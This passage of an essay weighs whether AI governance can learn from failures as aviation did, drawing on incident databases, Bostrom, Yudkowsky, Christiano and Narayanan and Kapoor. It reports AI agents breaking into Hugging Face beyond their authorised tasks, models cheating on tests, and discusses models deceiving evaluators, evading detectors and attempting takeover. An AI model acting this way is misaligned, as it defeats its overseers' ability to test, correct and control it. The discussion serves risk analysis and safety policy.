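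Sharing too little information also causes problems. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may pass on from developers' assessments of their internal use of AI, even though federal agencies may be better able to respond. They also credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with asking many of the most useful questions after the breach. These experts could ask them only because the basic facts were public.

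### What incident databases can show

Several public databases already collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions about alleged harm or near harm, and ranks its most frequent contributors to encourage more reports. The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions, while the OECD monitors news reports. Sidhu and colleagues explain that such databases can reveal incidents that a company's own monitoring misses, and put pressure on companies to improve.

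AI incident databases are useful for finding examples and spotting recurring kinds of harm. A count of their entries, like a count of ASRS reports, cannot show how often a harm happens, and journalists cover some incidents much more than others. The databases also define incidents differently. The OECD counts only events that led to harm, while AIAAIC also includes some that could have led to harm but did not.

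Even the well-known Hugging Face breach is hard to count. It could be one incident, several if each affected service counts separately, or about 700 if each participating agent does. Two databases could therefore record very different totals for the same events.

Causes are harder still to record, because news reports rarely contain the logs needed to establish them. One classification scheme sensibly lets editors mark a technical cause as "known" or "potential", but without logs they can seldom move a case from "potential" to "known". Before OpenAI published its findings in August, a database editor could have recorded that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not that staff had received an alert on 27 June. If investigators published a factual file on each serious incident, as the NTSB does, the databases could link to those files and sort cases by causes that investigators had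 examined.

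## Whether learning from failure can work when a failure may be irreversible

Investigators can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) considered disasters that would leave nobody to learn from them. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. One of his examples was a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose makers mistakenly gave it goals that led it to destroy humanity.

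Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot manage such risks. People have to foresee a danger that has never occurred and pay to prevent it. They cannot count on existing institutions and attitudes, because those developed through repeated experience of wars, epidemics and car accidents. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could check this only by calculation, because an experiment would have risked causing the disaster they feared.

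He acknowledged that some existential risks have milder versions. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy a species. But he thought most of the serious risks had no precedent. People still disagree about whether AI has a precedent.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this argument to AI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. He argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He does not think the problem is impossible, and expects that with unlimited retries people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

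Yudkowsky also accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over to dangerous ones. He and Nate Soares (2025) explain why in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when an AI is too weak to kill people or resist correction, and "After" begins when it could kill them if it preferred to. Developers have to test the AI's alignment Before, but it has to hold After, in conditions they could never fully test.

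Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992 and lost contact after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could retrieve the probe to repair it. But NASA lost only one spacecraft and later sent others to Mars, whereas Yudkowsky fears a failure that would end the programme and kill everyone in it.

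A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis is unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

### Why known problems persist

Yudkowsky argued in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that institutions can leave a problem unsolved even when people know the solution, and he gave three reasons. Those who could solve the problem may gain nothing by doing so. Decision-makers may be unable to tell which of many warnings to trust. Or everyone may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where each person is doing what is best for them given what everyone else does, so nobody can improve matters alone.

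One of his examples was the intravenous food that hospitals gave to babies with digestive problems. Its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. In one trial, 18 of 49 babies who received soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 who received fish oil. Yet American hospitals kept using soybean oil for years, because the regulator had not approved the fish oil version and researchers would have received little credit for a larger study that only confirmed the result.

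AI companies could face a similar problem. A company that delays a model to investigate a fault pays for the delay, while much of the benefit goes to other people. If five companies would all be safer by slowing down together, but each would lose customers by slowing down alone, all five may continue at the same pace. Bostrom made the same point about existential risks in general, arguing that markets tend to undersupply efforts to reduce them because everyone shares the benefits.

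Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, reported a mistake that he believes undermines one of the book's key points. Another of Yudkowsky's examples suggests that institutions can be slow without being hopeless. Infections from tubes in patients' veins killed about 60,000 Americans a year, although a five-item checklist could cut the infections by half or more. Hospitals neglected the checklist for years, but when many of them adopted such precautions, infections fell by 43 percent nationwide. Many people die during a delay like that, and if the risk were irreversible, everyone could die.

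### Does aviation answer the pessimists?

People who cite aviation in reply to this pessimism are making roughly the following argument:

1. Institutions can improve after failures.
2. Aviation's institutions did, and flying became much safer.
3. AI governance may therefore improve in the same way.

The conclusion is easy to defend because it is qualified with "may", so a single success is enough to support it. But governments need to know how likely success is.

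Institutions do not always improve. The large freight railways stalled over joining their reporting programme, and the government dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Even in aviation, nobody knows how much of the fall in deaths came from learning.

People also chose aviation as their example because it succeeded. Suppose 20 dangerous industries each had a one in five chance of learning well from failure. About four would succeed, and people could then study one of them and admire its methods. The next industry's chance would still be one in five, unless it shared whatever made those four succeed.

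Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a wider range of examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Companies in the garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and early aviation industries competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. These examples make the argument less dependent on aviation, but they are all successes. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

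The analogy also assumes that society can afford the failures. Aviation's early lessons came at the expense of passengers who had never agreed to provide them. But even the deadliest accident, a collision between two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people and left the industry able to investigate. Suppose instead that each of the 41 fatal accidents in 1985 had carried a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving that year would have been:

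0.99^41 ≈ 0.66

If each fatal aviation accident had carried a 1 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of having 100 accidents without an irreversible one would have been only 37 percent. Aviation had far more than 100 fatal accidents before it became as safe as it is now. AI developers could not learn the same way if even a small share of their failures were irreversible. They would have to learn mostly from failures too small to do lasting harm.

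### What smaller failures can teach

People can learn before a catastrophe if smaller failures are frequent and visible and share causes with it. For example, the United crew's early descent near Dulles in 1974 had the same cause as the TWA crash six weeks later.

AI failures are frequent enough to study. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Even at the lower rate, 10,000 runs would give researchers about 80 cases, far more than the handful of fatal airline accidents in a year.

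Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, about an eighth of the rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so cheating does not simply increase with capability. That is encouraging, but the wide range of cheating rates makes it hard to predict how the next model will behave.

Companies sometimes act on these warnings. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI may have been learning from an earlier failure, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the decision. The low cheating rate of GPT-6.2 Astra,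 which OpenAI released in mid-November, is consistent with a real improvement, although cheating is only one form of misalignment.

It is much harder to know whether these failures share causes with a possible catastrophe. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects many important problems to appear early enough to study. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that alignment must work on the first critical try, but says researchers can still learn a great deal beforehand. He complains that Yudkowsky often conflates the need to succeed on that try with an inability to learn before it. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that critics keep accusing Yudkowsky of denying that people can learn from experiments.

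Their real disagreement is about how similar weak and strong systems will be. Christiano points out that developers keep training models as their abilities gradually increase, so alignment does not have to hold across one huge jump in ability. Before anyone has an AI that can build molecular machines, they will have one that can do something slightly less impressive. He also thinks a model is unlikely to hide its abilities for long, because training favours models that perform impressively.

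Yudkowsky replies that some problems will appear only when a system is already dangerous, because an AI that could overpower its makers would have an option that no weaker system had. He guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AI systems begin to deceive their developers. He bases this only on placing deception in the middle of the order in which problems appear. Narayanan and Kapoor note that leading models already show some deception, so by Yudkowsky's estimate about half of the problems may still be unseen.

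Christiano thinks this matters less than it seems to, because developers who can solve deception will be able to study the other problems, and those who cannot will fail regardless.

Researchers could also try to deliberately produce future problems in weak models. Yudkowsky says that for this to work, they would have to predict all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work in stronger systems. If they had an 80 percent chance of success at each step, their chance of completing all three would be about 51 percent.

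A failed takeover attempt would be a much more obvious warning. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* suggests that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of success might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to follow. People could learn a lot from defeating it. But an AI with a 95 percent chance would still present a new situation, and the defences that stopped the weaker one might not stop it.

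Even an obvious precursor helps only if someone responds to it, and the FAA failed to respond before the 2025 Washington collision. Christiano is fairly pessimistic about this. He expects that companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time. In 2019 he thought there was about an even chance that humanity would rise to a new, very high-stakes challenge, and the response to COVID made him less confident. He is optimistic mainly about what researchers can learn, and he thinks the lack of pressure to solve alignment makes the institutional problem "vastly harder".

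### When a system can hide its failures

An AI might behave well only when it detects a test, whereas a cracked fuselage is just as weak during an inspection as at any other time. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that a system that understands its situation could mislead observers about its intentions and even its capabilities.

This creates a problem similar to the one with voluntary incident reports, because the number of failures testers count depends partly on how well they can detect them. If one model cheats in 8 percent of runs and testers catch a tenth of the cases, they will report a rate of 0.8 percent. A second model that cheats in 4 percent of runs and is caught every time will look five times worse, although it cheats half as often. There is no evidence that concealment explains Gray Swan's ranking, but a low score cannot rule it out.

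Repeating a test may not help. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If a model with such a goal would always pass the test, the chance stays at 10 percent after any number of passes. If the test would catch such a model half the time, and a harmless model always passes, one pass reduces the chance to:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053

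Passing five independent tests of this kind would reduce it to about 0.35 percent. But if all five rely on the model not realising it is in a test, they could all fail for the same reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on throughout a system's life. Developers have some advantages over a deceptive model because they can examine its internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and put safeguards outside the model. Investigators can still learn a lot from models that do not disguise their reasoning, as in the Hugging Face case.

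Yudkowsky warns that corrections can make deception harder to find. If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds bad intentions, they may have removed the intentions or only made them harder to detect. They can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for final checks. But if they reject every model that fails a check and keep trying until one passes, they may select a model whose bad intentions the check misses.

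He also points out that developers could detect a dangerous goal without knowing how to remove it. If they learned that a moderately capable model was planning to kill people, they would have good reason to stop using it, but they might still be unable to build a stronger model without the same goal.

### Months instead of decades

Airliner designs serve for decades and change little, so a lesson from one aircraft often applies to the next. AI companies now release their flagship models only months apart. If a company replaces its model every four months, a year-long investigation will finish three models later.

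The faster pace also has advantages. A company that runs a million agent tasks a day would run about 120 million in four months. If it saw no cases of a failure that it could reliably detect, it could use the earlier aircraft calculation to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure occurs in fewer than about 1 in 40 million tasks. An AI company can also correct a model on its own servers far more quickly than airlines could replace the 737's rudder controls.

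But some failures take longer to notice. Anthropic took at least eight weeks to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which is half the lifetime of the model in this example. The new model may also behave differently, so the 120 million tasks are weaker evidence about it.

The number of chances to learn depends on how much time passes between the first serious warnings and a system that could do irreversible harm. If it takes a year to discover, investigate and correct a problem, five years would allow about five rounds of learning, and one year would allow only one. Christiano thinks that AI will probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, and that it could take only months.

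Narayanan and Kapoor disagree about the time available, because they distinguish the development of AI from its use. In his slides on their work, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". They argue that organisations will not let an AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Regulators can speed up this process, as when Cruise, a driverless car company, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious competitor.

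The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied that the least cautious users will set the pace of adoption. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened largely without their institutions' involvement. The group expects AI companies to adopt each new model especially quickly, since they know how to use it and face little regulation.

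The Hugging Face breach supports this reply, because the agents were still in an internal test. Making an AI earn access gradually does not help if it can take access for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the breach did no irreversible harm and gave OpenAI a chance to improve its containment.

Their confidence that people can keep control also depends on how capable AI becomes. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that some of these predictions have already failed or soon will.

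Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project instead compares the risk to COVID in early 2020, when some people considered a pandemic too speculative to worry about and waited for evidence that came too late. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path, but nobody knows whether decisive evidence about AI would arrive before the danger.

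Narayanan and Kapoor recommend incident reporting, along with early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, as measures that would help whatever happens with AI. The AI Futures Project thinks controls on early systems could allow time to find better solutions. Yudkowsky is more doubtful, and thinks even a pause by the largest developers would only postpone the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

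Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they acknowledge that the American government has invested little in resilience, partly because doing so requires many agencies and other organisations to work together. They still prefer improving ordinary policymaking to restricting who can have powerful AI, because they expect restrictions to delay its spread by a few months at most.
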